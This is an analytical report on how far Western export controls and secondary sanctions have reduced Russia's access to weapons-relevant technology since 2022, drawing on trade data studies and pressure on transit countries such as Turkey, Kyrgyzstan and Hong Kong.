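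A stricter group would probably be small. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce stringent controls, and European governments worry that a new group would openly target China and damage their trade. A few major producers could still achieve a lot if they were the only source of a machine, and they would find it easier to share intelligence and decide quickly. For goods that many countries make, the members would mostly lose sales to outsiders.

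Abolishing Wassenaar would also cause problems, because many countries base their national laws on its lists. A new group could avoid this by working alongside it. In 2001, long before the current deadlock, an American study group advised Washington to improve Wassenaar and meanwhile build an additional framework with close allies. International Information Programs, a US State Department office, published the recommendations. The parallel lists are already a loose version of such a framework, and CSIS reports that experts see the American licence exception as a more flexible alternative to a new regime.

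A veto over members' sales would fix the problem in the example of Canada and Italy if both joined. It would not oblige a transit country outside the group to inspect a container or stop a local trader from reselling legally bought goods. COCOM had a veto and still had to bargain with neutral countries one by one. In April 2024, Japan's trade ministry raised the possibility of similar cooperation with Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines, which are outside Wassenaar. Wassenaar's secretariat holds regular talks with 45 partner countries, but these talks do not commit any country to stop a shipment.

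## How much controlled technology has reached Russia since 2022?

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a coalition of countries almost stopped selling it the components and machines that its weapons makers need. Russia still gets many of these goods, mainly through mainland China and Hong Kong. Estimates of the fall in its total imports of them range from about a sixth to more than half, depending on which goods, records and dates researchers compare. Russia pays more for many of the goods, and firms that depended on them have lost output. But the Ukrainian government estimates that Russian missile production rose in 2023.

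The coalition coordinated its controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, of which Russia is a member. The KSE Institute, a think tank at the Kyiv School of Economics, tracks the results every quarter. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) lists the coalition's members as the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, Norway, Switzerland, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. In the 1980s, COCOM's members worried that the last three were routes to the Soviet bloc. China, India, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates have not joined the coalition.

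### Fifty product codes

Customs services classify goods with the Harmonized System, whose six-digit codes mean the same in every country. The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan call the goods under 50 of these codes "common high priority items" because they consider them the most important to Russian weapons. The list guides enforcement, but the coalition's bans cover far more goods, around 6,000 of the more detailed ten-digit codes that Russian customs officers use.

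Even a six-digit code is broad. Code 854231 covers processors and controllers, so a chip for a washing machine can have the same code as one for a cruise missile. Trade in the 50 codes therefore shows how many goods Russia could have used in weapons and overstates how many it did use.

The list has six tiers, and Russia's suppliers changed differently in each, according to the first tracker and the second *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock 2026).

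| Tier | Goods | Change since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits | Hong Kong became the largest supplier |
| 2 | Wireless and satellite navigation equipment, passive electronic components | Coalition sales of network equipment to Russia's customs-union partners rose |
| 3.A | Other electronic components, navigation equipment, digital cameras | China's share grew, and Indian exports jumped briefly in 2024 |
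| 3.B | Bearings, optical parts and other mechanical components | Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand replaced much of what Europe had sold, probably with little overall decline |
| 4.A | Equipment for making and testing electronics | Russia pays well above world prices |
| 4.B | Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts | Imports rose, the only tier where they did |

Integrated circuits have been the hardest to replace. Russia bought about $20 million worth a month from the Netherlands in 2021, but $63 million in December, apparently to stockpile before the invasion. Hong Kong's monthly sales since then have hardly made up for the lost Dutch supply, let alone the chips Russia used to buy from Germany, Czechia and South Korea. Hong Kong, rather than mainland China, took over from the coalition in supplying processors and other integrated circuits. Most of Hong Kong's chip exports are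 re-exports, so Risinger and Hilgenstock suspect that coalition companies made most of these chips.

China's share of Russia's imports has grown, but the value of its sales has not always risen. In static converters, which change one form of electric current into another, China replaced the coalition. Each supplied about half of Russia's imports in 2021, and by 2025 China supplied 95%. In parts for transmitters, radar and displays, China's share rose from 39% to 81%, but the value of its exports fell by more than half, so Russia's total imports of those parts must have fallen by at least three-quarters.

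Sales from new suppliers can also fall quickly. India's sales of tier 3.A goods to Russia averaged at most $10 million a month in 2023 and reached $137 million in August 2024. They fell to $7 million in September 2024, after the United States warned Indian banks.

### Counting imports that Russia doesn't report

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so researchers estimate its imports by adding up what other countries report selling to it. These figures are called mirror data. If China reports $10 million of processors shipped to Russia in May and Turkey reports $1 million, the estimate of Russia's processor imports for May is $11 million plus whatever the remaining countries report.

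Some important countries report late or not at all. The United Arab Emirates publishes no product-level figures, although KSE earlier found that about 5% of Russia's high priority imports came from there in 2023. When Risinger and colleagues wrote the first tracker, Kazakhstan's figures ended in February 2024 and Thailand's in February 2025, Thailand's highest month on record. Governments under pressure to cut this trade also have a reason to hide it.

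Countries that report their trade have accounted for 97% to 98% of Russia's total imports since 2010, but that share covers all goods, most of which nobody needs to conceal. Risinger and colleagues compared mirror data with records of individual Russian transactions and found that the mirror data missed a meaningful amount of trade in high-priority items. China and Hong Kong were two important sources of the difference.

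In the mirror data, Russia's imports of high priority items fell to well under half of their pre-invasion average in early 2022, then began to recover late that year as China sold more. According to the trackers, their total value has been down by more than half "for an extended period" and has not returned to its pre-war level. China's share has risen from 25–30% to 75–85%. The coalition once supplied more than half, but its direct sales have practically disappeared.

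### The 10% fall

Two years earlier, KSE researchers had been much gloomier. Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024) reported in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* that Russia's imports of high priority items in the first ten months of 2023 were only 10% below their pre-sanctions level.

The two results measure slightly different things. The list had 45 codes in 2023, five fewer than now. The 2024 study also stopped in October 2023, during the recovery, whereas the trackers run into late 2025. The biggest difference is in the data source. Bilousova and colleagues used Russian records of individual transactions, which have become less complete since 2023. These records include shipments from the Emirates and show a bigger role for Hong Kong. They show that 53% of the goods came from mainland China and 23% from Hong Kong in 2023. Mirror data put China's share at around 75%, which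 suggests that they miss much of Hong Kong's trade.

The 10% figure also doesn't match the study's own total. Imports of $8.77 billion over ten months come to $877 million a month, about 16% less than the pre-sanctions average of $1.04 billion. The study gives $932 million a month for 2023. That number matches the average for August 2022 to October 2023, so the study probably included the last five months of 2022 by mistake. Its figure for a broader group of 485 military-related products has the same discrepancy.

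The choice of baseline makes an even larger difference, because Russia stocked up at the end of 2021. The comparisons below use the study's monthly averages.

| Baseline | Imports per month | January–October 2023 against baseline |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021–February 2022 | $1.04 billion | −16% |
| The same period without October–December 2021 | About $890 million | Almost unchanged |
| October–December 2021 | $1.59 billion | −45% |
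| March–July 2022 | $565 million | +55% |

The Russian transaction records are probably more accurate than the mirror data for 2023. The threat of sanctions has likely made missing reports more common since 2022, which would make the fall in the mirror data look too large. The Russian records also have gaps, because they omit some trade with Russia's customs-union partners. No comparable Russian source exists for 2024 and 2025, so the size of the fall in those years is much less certain.

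### Whose technology is it?

The Russian records also contain information that mirror data lack. Suppose an American company designs a chip, a factory in Malaysia makes it, a firm in Hong Kong sells it and a freight company ships it from Turkey. Mirror data would record this as a Turkish export. Bilousova and colleagues could use the Russian records to trace each stage, and the coalition's share of the same imports varies greatly depending on which stage is used.

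| High priority items, January–October 2023 | Coalition | Mainland China | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of the producer | 43.9% | 41.0% | not given |
| Place of manufacture | 20.9% | 63.1% | not given |
| Location of the final seller | 9.7% | 38.0% | 30.9% |
| Place of dispatch to Russia | 4.8% | 53.2% | 22.7% |

Less than 5% of these goods, by value, were shipped to Russia from coalition countries such as Germany and Japan, but coalition companies were responsible for almost half. Intel products accounted for $351 million of the total and those of Analog Devices, another American chipmaker, for $269 million. About a quarter of the goods came from factories that coalition companies use in third countries, mostly in China. Some of the sales were legal because the controls contain many exemptions.

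The weapons contain an even higher proportion of coalition technology. By January 2024 Ukraine's anti-corruption agency had catalogued about 2,800 foreign components from Russian weapons. Companies based in coalition countries had made 95% of them, including 72% made by American companies, while Chinese companies had made 4%. The catalogue lists only the parts investigators could identify, and Russia may have bought some of them before 2022, so these percentages don't describe its current imports. But they suggest that Russian weapons designers had not found good substitutes.

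### Re-export or replacement supply?

When China sells Russia more sensors, traders may be re-exporting German ones or Chinese factories may be making their own. Both have the same six-digit customs code, so economists have had to look for indirect signs of re-exporting.

Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023), in *The Eurasian roundabout*, studied Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which share a customs union with Russia and can send goods there with few checks. They compared EU and UK exports of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods to these countries and to the rest of the world, before and after the sanctions. Each comparison rules out a different innocent explanation for a rise in exports. If Russian emigrants had raised demand in Kyrgyzstan, for example, imports of unsanctioned goods would have grown too. If European factories had made more of a sanctioned product, exports to other countries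 would also have grown.

After these adjustments, exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by about an extra 30%. The economists found no such pattern for Georgia, Azerbaijan, Mongolia or Turkey, which border Russia by land or sea but are outside the customs union. Exports of sanctioned goods from the three countries to Russia also grew 55% to 75% more than exports of other goods.

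Between March and December 2022, sales of sanctioned goods from the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States to the three countries rose by $4.3 billion, less than 10% of the fall in direct sales to Russia. For some products, the rise was much larger relative to the fall. European exports of computers to the three countries grew by $115 million, more than twice the $49 million fall in direct sales to Russia.

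Some goods exported from Europe never reached the destination listed on their papers. Until 2021, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan recorded about as many imports from Europe as European countries recorded exports to them. In 2022 the ratio of imports to exports fell by about 50 percentage points for sanctioned goods and by about 15 for others. For one group of engine parts, it fell from 95% to 17%. About $0.8 billion of sanctioned goods went missing this way, probably in transit through Russia.

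In the later KSE work, Risinger and Hilgenstock also found little evidence that coalition exporters had shifted high-priority sales to the customs union on a large scale, apart from network equipment from Sweden, the United States and Latvia. They couldn't run the same check on Hong Kong, Turkey or the Emirates, because these places buy so much from the coalition that extra orders for Russia don't stand out.

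In *High-priority battlefield items and television sets*, Bank of Finland economists Korhonen and Simola (2024) collected monthly mirror data on machinery and electronics for 2018 to 2023 from 26 countries that had imposed sanctions on Russia and 14 that had not. The sanctioning countries' sales of sanctioned goods to Russia fell from $2.4 billion a month in 2021 to $0.3 billion in 2023. Sales from the other countries rose from $2.4 billion to $3.2 billion a month, so the total fell by 27%.

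The result for high priority items depends on the statistical method. In a standard regression on the logarithm of trade values, sales of these items to Russia from countries without sanctions grew by about 110% more than sales of unsanctioned goods. With Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood, a method that many trade economists prefer, the difference disappeared. The standard regression counts a rise from $1,000 to $2,000 as much as one from $10 million to $20 million, while the Poisson method gives large flows more weight. The most likely explanation is that many small suppliers sold Russia much more, while the large flows grew no faster than trade in unsanctioned goods. Neither method can distinguish goods made in the exporting country from re-exports.

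Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, tried to connect the two legs of the journey. If Turkish traders are passing on European goods, Turkey's sales of a product to Russia should rise and fall with its purchases of that product from the EU. Ito tested this with annual data for 2019 to 2024, estimating for each transit country an equation of roughly this form:

ln(exports) = β₁ ln(imports) + β₂ ln(imports) × R + controls

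R equals 1 when the imports come from the EU, the exports go to Russia, the product is under sanctions and the year is 2022 or later, and 0 otherwise. β₂ therefore measures any additional link between imports from the EU and exports to Russia that appeared after the invasion.

Most of Ito's estimates of β₂ are between 0.02 and 0.03. They are higher for high-priority items from India (0.092) and Turkey (0.077), and there is no measurable link for those from Azerbaijan. Even Turkey's estimate is small. Suppose Turkey buys $10 million of a product from the EU and sells $2 million of it to Russia. If its EU purchases double, the estimate implies that its sales to Russia rise by about 5%, or $110,000. If traders re-exported all the additional goods, those sales would rise by $10 million. Ito concludes that Russia mostly found other suppliers and that re-export was limited.

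Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used Russian customs records up to December 2023, which list both the country that shipped a good and the country that made it. Imports of sanctioned products from countries friendly to Russia, such as China and Turkey, rose by nearly 150%. Almost all of the increase was in goods made outside the country that shipped them, and about two-thirds of it came originally from countries that had imposed sanctions on Russia.

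Several features of Ito's method could explain why he found so little re-export:

- It covers only goods from the EU. An American or Taiwanese chip that reaches Russia through Turkey doesn't count.
- It relies on what transit countries record as imports, so it misses goods that disappear on the way.
- A trader can sell Russia goods that Turkey would have imported anyway. Sales to Russia then rise without any increase in purchases from the EU.
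- China buys far more from the EU than it sends to Russia, so even large re-exports might hardly change its import figures.

A record of where the goods in each shipment were made is better evidence than a correlation between two trade flows, though importers may give a false origin. The customs data also count a chip from an American company's factory in China as Chinese, which understates the coalition's part in the trade. Chupilkin and colleagues' estimate of less than 10% is compatible with these findings, because it covers three small economies and only the first ten months of sanctions.

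Re-export seems to account for most of the recovery in Russia's sanctioned imports through 2023. The pattern varies by product, and China has clearly begun making replacements for converters and machine tools. No one has published a comparable breakdown by origin for 2024 or 2025, when China had more time to build up its own production.

### What Russia pays

In *Working Around Sanctions*, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), economists at the French research centre CEPII, accept that Russia can get most of what it wants and look for the effect of sanctions in the prices it pays. They used Russian and partner-country trade declarations to compare the volume of each product Russia imported in 2021 and 2023. Countries that had not imposed sanctions had fully replaced the lost supply for 73% of high priority product codes, but for only 37% of all sanctioned products.

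This can be consistent with a fall in total imports because the percentage counts every code equally, so bearings count as much as processors. It also ignores quality. Before the war, Russia paid on average 78% more for a product from the countries that later imposed sanctions than for the same product from other countries, so the new suppliers' goods are probably worse. The calculation leaves out Belarus and Kazakhstan because their data are too poor.

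For high priority items from countries that have not sanctioned Russia, the price on arrival in Russia rose by 122%. The export price rose by about 45%, and the ratio of the arrival price to the export price rose by 53% (1.45 × 1.53 is about 2.22). Emlinger and Lefebvre treat the difference between the two prices as transport and insurance costs. Freight is unlikely to add so much to the price of a small, valuable chip, so the difference may also include the profits of intermediaries who resell the goods.

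For Russian imports as a whole, transport and insurance added only about 3%, and exporters' prices rose by about 9%. Re-exported goods had not become more expensive than others, so the economists attribute most of the overall increase to wider profit margins. They inferred this by ruling out other explanations and did not observe any seller's costs.

Risinger and Hilgenstock calculated a different price gap, between what Russia pays China for a high priority item and what China's other customers pay. By 2025 Russia was paying about four times as much, a premium of about 300%. The premium existed before the war, doubled in 2023 when Chinese sales rose sharply, and then kept growing. It was smallest for chips and wireless equipment. For machine tools it rose from a modest level to nearly 300%, as Russia expanded its arms factories and lost access to the coalition's manufacturers, which include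 the best in the world.

Russia's premium over world prices was below 50% for most of the war, even though China supplies three-quarters or more of its high priority imports. This premium can be much lower than the premium over what China charges other customers. Suppose China sells a component to other countries for $10 and to Russia for $40, while the world average, which includes better Western models, is $30. Russia then pays 300% more than China's other customers but only 33% more than the world price. Russia also buys wireless equipment at a discount from countries other than China, which lowers its average premium.

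A premium can reflect a different mix of products as well as a mark-up on the same product. If Russian firms order advanced processors from China while other customers buy cheap controllers under the same code, Russia's average price will be higher even if nobody overcharges. This could explain why Russia already paid more in 2021, but only a very large change in what Russia orders could account for all of the later increase.

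Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that results of this kind depend heavily on method. Countries count some goods by item and others by weight, and about 76% of the trade by value has an item count. Risinger and Hilgenstock capped extreme prices, which are common in trade data, and weighted the average by quantity, so cheap goods that sell in large numbers have the most influence. They don't claim that export controls caused the premium over world prices, and they don't report whether it is statistically significant. The premium seems to have shrunk in recent months, and they have not yet established why.

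With prices higher, the quantity of goods reaching Russia has probably fallen even more than their value, as Risinger and colleagues also expect.

### Did Russian factories produce less?

Egorov and colleagues followed the effect into the Russian economy. The coalition banned goods that had made up 36% of Russia's imports by value before the war. Imports of the banned products from the countries that banned them fell by 55% compared with other imports, and by nearly 72% by the end of 2023. Other routes made up for about half of the loss. Russia's total imports of sanctioned products ended up 27% lower than they would have been if they had followed the same path as unsanctioned ones. (Korhonen and Simola's 27% is a simple change in value between two years, so the match is a coincidence.)

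The researchers then compared the accounts of firms that had imported the banned goods before the war with those of firms in the same industry that hadn't. Revenue at the importing firms fell by about 14% relative to the others, and the gap was similar in 2022 and 2023. Firms' stockpiles did not delay the damage much, nor did new suppliers repair it within two years. Revenue fell by about 20% at science and technology firms, and it also fell at firms that had at some point worked on military contracts.

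Output fell across whole industries that had depended on the banned goods, so rivals did not make up for the affected firms' lost production. The value of these firms' government contracts fell by 31%, so the Russian state did not compensate them with more orders. Railway shipment records show that firms also lost sales when their suppliers or customers had depended on the banned imports.

This is the best available evidence that the controls did more than cost Russia money, but the 14% loss is relative to firms that didn't need the banned goods. If war spending raised sales by 30% at those firms and by 12% at firms that did need the goods, the second group would be about 14% behind even though its sales had grown. The estimate also comes from ordinary company accounts, which don't show missile or drone output.

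Direct estimates, however, suggest that Russia's weapons output has risen. Bilousova and colleagues cite Ukrainian government figures that put Russian missile production at about 50 a month in 2022, 100 by the middle of 2023 and 115 by the end of that year. Ukraine's government wants tighter controls, so it has a reason to stress Russia's success, but Russia did launch more missiles in December 2023 than in any other month that year. Russia also learned to build Iran's Shahed drones at home.

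Russia may have kept its weapons plants supplied at the expense of civilian factories. It might have built still more missiles without the controls, but no study cited here estimates how many. Ukrainian specialists who took apart captured weapons told Bilousova and colleagues that they saw no clear evidence that Russia was replacing advanced coalition components with Chinese or Russian ones.

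## Has pressure on third countries reduced the flow to Russia?

Western pressure on third countries has probably cut Russia's access to European goods a good deal, especially since the United States threatened foreign banks in December 2023. The pressure has had less effect on Russia's total imports, because traders found other ways to pay and China makes many of the goods itself. The EU can also restrict exports to an entire country. It first did so in April 2026, against Kyrgyzstan, and no second case was known by early December.

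### Five kinds of pressure

Suppose a trading company in Istanbul buys a German machine tool, resells it to a Russian arms factory and receives the money through a Turkish bank. Western governments can pressure the Turkish government, the trading company, the bank or the German manufacturer.

Diplomats usually approach the transit country's government first. The EU's sanctions envoy, David O'Sullivan, visits these countries, shows officials suspicious trade figures and asks them to stop the re-exports, but his visits don't oblige them to act.

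Governments can also restrict trade with specific companies by listing them. BIS keeps the Entity List of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled American goods, and it usually refuses the licence. The US Treasury can go further and bar Americans from dealing with a company at all. The EU has its own list of companies that face tighter limits on dual-use exports, and added 60 names in April 2026. They included firms in China, the Emirates, Turkey, Thailand, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, according to Yep.uz's *EU imposes sanctions on two Uzbek companies and activates mechanism against Kyrgyzstan* (2026). A listing applies to a named company, so its owner may be able to keep trading under a new name.

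The threat to banks comes from Executive Order 14114, which President Biden signed on 22 December 2023. *U.S. Starts Targeting Banks That Help Russian War in Ukraine* (Tandon, 2023) reported that the order allows the United States to sanction foreign banks that support companies already under sanctions for supplying Russia's defence industry. Such banks risk losing access to the American financial system, which they need to settle payments in dollars. At first, foreign banks could still serve Russians whom the United States had sanctioned for other reasons, but the Treasury greatly widened the order's reach in June 2024, according to the financial blogger Koning (2024).

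The EU puts some of the burden on its own exporters. Since March 2024, contracts for certain sensitive goods have had to forbid re-export to Russia, unless the buyer is in one of a few partner countries. A German manufacturer could then claim against a Turkish company that resold its goods to Russia, but only if it found out about the resale. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2026/508* (2026) required a similar clause for sales of tankers. A seller that checked the buyer properly and acted in good faith isn't liable if the buyer breaks the clause.

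The last measure bans EU firms from exporting particular goods to a whole country. The EU created this power in June 2023 as a "last resort", according to the Atlantic Council's *EU targets Kyrgyzstan as Brussels seeks to prevent Russian sanctions evasion*. Unlike the American order, it doesn't punish foreigners for dealing with Russia. According to Sibona's *Tackling Circumvention of EU Sanctions* (2024), the EU's rules have a limited scope because it has historically opposed secondary sanctions. A ban on European exports to a transit country also doesn't stop American or Chinese goods from taking the same route.

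### The threat to foreign banks

Foreign banks reacted quickly to the American order. Turkish banks stopped all transactions with Russia for a month, according to the blog Moneyness (2024). In June 2024 the Russian division of the Bank of China stopped dealing with Russian lenders that were under American sanctions, as The Moscow Times' *Bank of China Halts Payments With Sanctioned Russian Lenders* (2024) reported. According to The Insider's *No turning around*, banks were sending back about 80% of yuan payments.

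Experts quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *Chinese banks curb Russia transactions with eye on global financial markets* said that Chinese banks were afraid of losing access to dollars, although Washington did not initially carry out its threat. Even an unlikely threat can deter a large bank. If a hypothetical bank earns $10 million a year from Russian payments and $2 billion from its dollar business, a 1% chance of losing the dollar business outweighs the Russian earnings.

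Trade also fell in 2024. The figures below come from Koning (citing the Russian news outlet The Bell), *China stops paying Russia cargo train shipments*, the analysis site Re: Russia (2024), and *Russia’s weak spot*, a study by the Warsaw think tank OSW.

| Trade, all goods | Period | Change from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Russian imports from Turkey | Early 2024 | −34% |
| Russian imports from Kazakhstan | Early 2024 | −25% |
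| Chinese exports to Russia | March 2024 | −16% |
| Chinese exports to Russia | April 2024 | −14% |
| Russian imports from Turkey | July–September 2024 | −12% |
| All Russian imports | January–August 2024 | −8% |

These figures include food and clothing as well as machine tools, so they are only a rough guide to trade in strategic goods. The order may not have caused all of the fall. The Russian financial expert Egor Susin cited the high level of trade a year earlier as a major reason for the drop in China's exports, though he added that the drop might also point to payment problems.

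Banks also refused payments for goods that were not under sanctions, according to OSW. American officials had reason to expect this, since banks that are unsure of the rules may abandon a whole line of business (BNN Bloomberg's *Treasury drafts banks in fight against Russia with new sanctions*). A returned payment could therefore have been for a civilian purchase such as a family car, while an arms factory that badly needs a component can afford to pay more to get its money through.

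Russian importers soon found other ways to pay. bne IntelliNews' *Russia dumping the dollar for the yuan is an imperfect sanctions fix* describes them queuing to open accounts at the Shanghai office of VTB, a Russian state bank, after some Chinese banks turned them away. It also cites an EU study in which a typical import deal could involve as many as 50 intermediaries. A small regional bank with no dollar business has much less to fear from US sanctions than the Bank of China does. *China's Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* (2025), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that by November 2025 regional Chinese banks were processing payments for sanctioned oil through shell companies and other middlemen.

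Re: Russia estimates that these detours cost importers perhaps 4% to 5% of a transaction's value. Turkey's exports to Russia recovered from $2 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $2.3 billion in the third, still below the $2.6 billion of a year earlier. The economist Elina Ribakova (2025) testified in February that the threat of secondary sanctions had significantly hindered payments and even trade between China and Russia.

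Risinger and Hilgenstock looked for the order's effect in prices. Neither the premium Russia pays China for high priority items nor its premium over world prices rose immediately after December 2023. But the order could have raised Russia's costs without these premiums showing it. They were calculated from the prices exporters report, which would leave out most of what a Russian buyer pays middlemen for handling the money. Even if reported prices included that whole cost, the effect would be hard to detect because monthly prices in these data vary a great deal. If a component costs other customers $10 and Russia $40, an extra 5% would raise Russia's price to $42 and the premium from 300% to 320%.

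An earlier measure against Russian banks hardly affected Chinese sellers. Jiao estimates that after the first Russian banks lost access to SWIFT, the international payment messaging network, exports to Russia fell by 24% from the EU and 53% from the United States, but by less than 5% from China. The 2023 order put Chinese banks themselves at risk, which may be why they took it more seriously.

### Did fewer European goods get through?

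The most direct evidence on re-exports comes from *The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods* (Scheckenhofer, Teti et al., 2026), a study by economists at Germany's ifo Institute and their colleagues. It found that direct EU exports of the banned goods to Russia stopped once the EU had closed the gaps in its early bans, but that traders used indirect routes instead. The bans raised the cost of the trade by only 19%, whereas a fully enforced ban would make it prohibitively expensive. After governments enforced the bans more strictly and put political pressure on intermediary countries in early 2024, exports fell to 8% of their pre-war level.

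That is a large effect, and the timing fits. But the American order, the EU's contract clause and new listings of traders came within a few months of each other, so the study can't show which mattered most. The 8% also covers only goods from the EU. If a Russian factory replaces a German sensor with a Chinese one, the figure falls, but the factory may not lose any output.

The routes may have changed too. The ifo Institute's *Russia Circumventing Sanctions via CIS Countries and Turkey* (2024) suggested that circumvention through China was less common than through Turkey and the former Soviet states. According to Komersant Ukrainian's *Third countries as transit points*, the 2026 study put 36% of the indirect trade in European military goods through Turkey, 23% through China, 16% through Hong Kong and 10% through the Emirates, so China and Hong Kong together carried slightly more than Turkey.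 The two studies may not be directly comparable, but the difference between them is what one would expect if pressure on Turkish banks had pushed traders eastwards.

Some firms in transit countries were much easier to influence than others. *To Comply or Not to Comply* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses records of individual shipments from major neutral countries. Companies there with headquarters in sanctioning countries cut their sales of sanctioned products to Russia, while domestic firms increased theirs. Firms that exported a lot to the sanctioning countries were more likely to comply, because they risked losing their Western customers. Firms that bought many of their inputs from the sanctioning countries were more likely to send sanctioned products on to Russia, because they had a supply of Western goods to resell.

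A theoretical study also supports pressure on third parties. Funke and Wende (2025), in *The limited effectiveness of sanctions on Russia*, modelled trade between three economies, including loopholes, workarounds and countermeasures. In the model, evasion limits what sanctions achieve, but secondary sanctions aimed at particular goods and firms substantially reduce Russia's imports of critical technology. This result depends on the model's assumptions, so it supports the ifo findings but does not independently confirm them.

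### Turkey, the Emirates and Hong Kong

Turkey, a NATO member and a candidate to join the EU, was the largest route for European military goods. S&P Global's *Navigating sanctions evasion* (2024) found that shipments of high priority items from Turkey to Russia rose 314% from 2022 to 2023. Half of the 2023 shipments originated outside Turkey, including 33% from EU countries. Air freight carried 29% of the trade, and more than 88% of that left from Istanbul's new airport, so customs officers there could have checked about a quarter of the trade.

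The change in 2024 came mostly from Turkish banks, which had more to lose than the traders. OSW's *A game of cat and mouse* (2025) argues that countries such as Turkey help Russia for profit but earn much more from the West, and that Western pressure on them has largely worked. Turkey's behavior fits Early's prediction that allies will undercut sanctions when the trade is lucrative. The banks' response supports the argument by Downs and colleagues that penalties are needed.

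The effect of pressure on the United Arab Emirates is harder to judge. American officials have listed many companies there, but without product-level trade figures outsiders can't tell whether sales to Russia fell afterwards. The United States also has other interests in the Gulf. Edward Fishman, a former Treasury official, asked in Deccan Herald's *Why haven’t sanctions stopped Russia*, "do you really want to strain your relationship with the UAE or China?"

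Pressure on Hong Kong has mainly meant listing individual companies. In June 2024 the United States added about 300 names to its sanctions list, about 50 of them in mainland China or Hong Kong. The EU listed more Hong Kong companies in April and July 2026. Hong Kong is still the main replacement source for the coalition's chips, and its trade data are too incomplete to show how the listings affected total sales.

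### Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan

24.KG's *EU Sanctions Envoy in Bishkek* reports that O'Sullivan has praised Kazakhstan for taking "significant measures" to prevent the transit of military goods. Kazakhstan's reported exports of high priority items to Russia fell by 4% while those of Turkey, India and Thailand were rising, according to S&P Global. But Kazakhstan is still the most common destination in suspected schemes to supply Russia through its customs union, Risinger and Hilgenstock write. The Insider's *EU bans sale of CNC machines to Kyrgyzstan* reports that in 2024 a Latvian-registered company sent Russia $1.3 million worth of Western automation equipment through Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan.

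Kyrgyzstan received similar requests and did less to satisfy the EU. In the first ten months of 2025, its imports of high priority items from the EU were almost nine times their pre-war level, and its exports of such items to Russia were 13 times their pre-war level. O'Sullivan visited in February 2026 and said that Kyrgyz firms were importing European machine tools and radio equipment solely to re-export them. He also mentioned EU grants of about €600 million since 1991 and loans of more than €1 billion.

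Two months later the Council of the EU concluded that Kyrgyzstan had not adopted or enforced sufficient measures, and that the risk of circumvention there was "systematic and persistent". It banned EU exports to Kyrgyzstan of metalworking machining centres and of equipment for transmitting voice and data, including network routers. Risinger and Hilgenstock had seen sales of network equipment to the customs union rise, and the second category includes that equipment.

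Two campaign groups criticised the ban because it left out the other high priority items (Freedom for Eurasia's *SCAP and FFE call on the EU to ban exports* (2026)). The Council's decision gives percentages without values, so the amount of trade affected can't be worked out from it. No published estimate yet covers Kyrgyz exports after the ban. A trader could also try to order the same machines through a neighbouring country.

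Four places carried 85% of the indirect trade in the ifo study, and Kyrgyzstan wasn't one of them. The law firm Kinstellar points out that the EU could apply the same test, based on trade figures, to other countries. Partsvania, in *EU's 20th Sanctions Package*, doubts that the EU will be as firm with China, Turkey, the Emirates or India as it was with Kyrgyzstan, because they matter much more to its economy and foreign policy.

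### China's position and its countermeasures

China is both a transit country and a rival producer, so better customs checks could stop only part of its trade with Russia. To stop Chinese factories from selling Russia their own products, Western governments would have to threaten the factories' banks or foreign suppliers.

Carrying out such threats would also hurt the American economy. If Washington sanctioned a major Chinese bank, many American companies would be unable to pay their Chinese suppliers, and shortages could spread from electronics to medicines, as Deccan Herald notes. This gives the biggest banks some protection, though they also have the most to lose from sanctions.

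China has responded to European listings with listings of its own. On 23 July 2026 the EU announced its 21st package of sanctions, which included 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong. The next day China put 14 EU organisations on its export control list. Asked about the decision, a commerce ministry spokesperson first described the EU's package and then cited national security and non-proliferation obligations, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

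Chinese exporters may no longer supply those 14 organisations with dual-use items, and foreign companies and individuals may not pass on dual-use items of Chinese origin to them. In China's view, a European manufacturer on the list therefore can't legally buy Chinese dual-use parts from a dealer in Singapore. The United States has long applied this kind of extraterritorial control to re-exports of its own technology. If China continues to match EU listings one for one, a European company may lose some of its supplies for each Chinese trader the EU lists.

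### Europe acts without Washington

Coordination between Western governments weakened in 2025 because American policy changed, according to SIPRI. In August, the Free Russia Foundation's *The Evolution of Sanctions* (2025) recommended that the US government resume regular updates to its sanctions lists, including adding exporters of dual-use technology, and that Congress examine how staff cuts had affected enforcement. The American threat to banks remained formally in force, but banks rely on new listings to learn which customers have become risky.

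Washington still used the threat of secondary sanctions in October 2025, when it sanctioned the Russian oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil and warned that foreign firms dealing with them could be sanctioned too (FREE Policy Briefs' *U.S. Sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil*). These measures put pressure on Russia's income and affected its purchases of components only indirectly.

The EU went further on its own in 2026, though all 27 members must approve every sanctions package. Hungary held up the April package until shortly after its government lost an election (Steptoe, *Sanctions Update*, 2026). On 12 October the EU added 826 companies and 743 of their executives, its largest round of Russian listings. It took the companies from a Russian government list of defence firms eligible for subsidies (Crowell & Moring, *EU Adds Nearly 1,600 Russia Sanctions Listings, Targeting Defense Supply Chains*,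 2026). Three days later it listed three people and nine organisations for importing sanctioned goods into Russia and for evading energy and financial sanctions (Council of the EU, *Closing loopholes*, 2026).

In late November the European Commission was proposing to ban EU companies from dealing with cryptocurrency firms registered in Kyrgyzstan, according to BlackSeaNews' *ЄС готує «удар» по схемі обходу Росією санкцій через Киргизстан*. Russian importers have used such firms to avoid banks.

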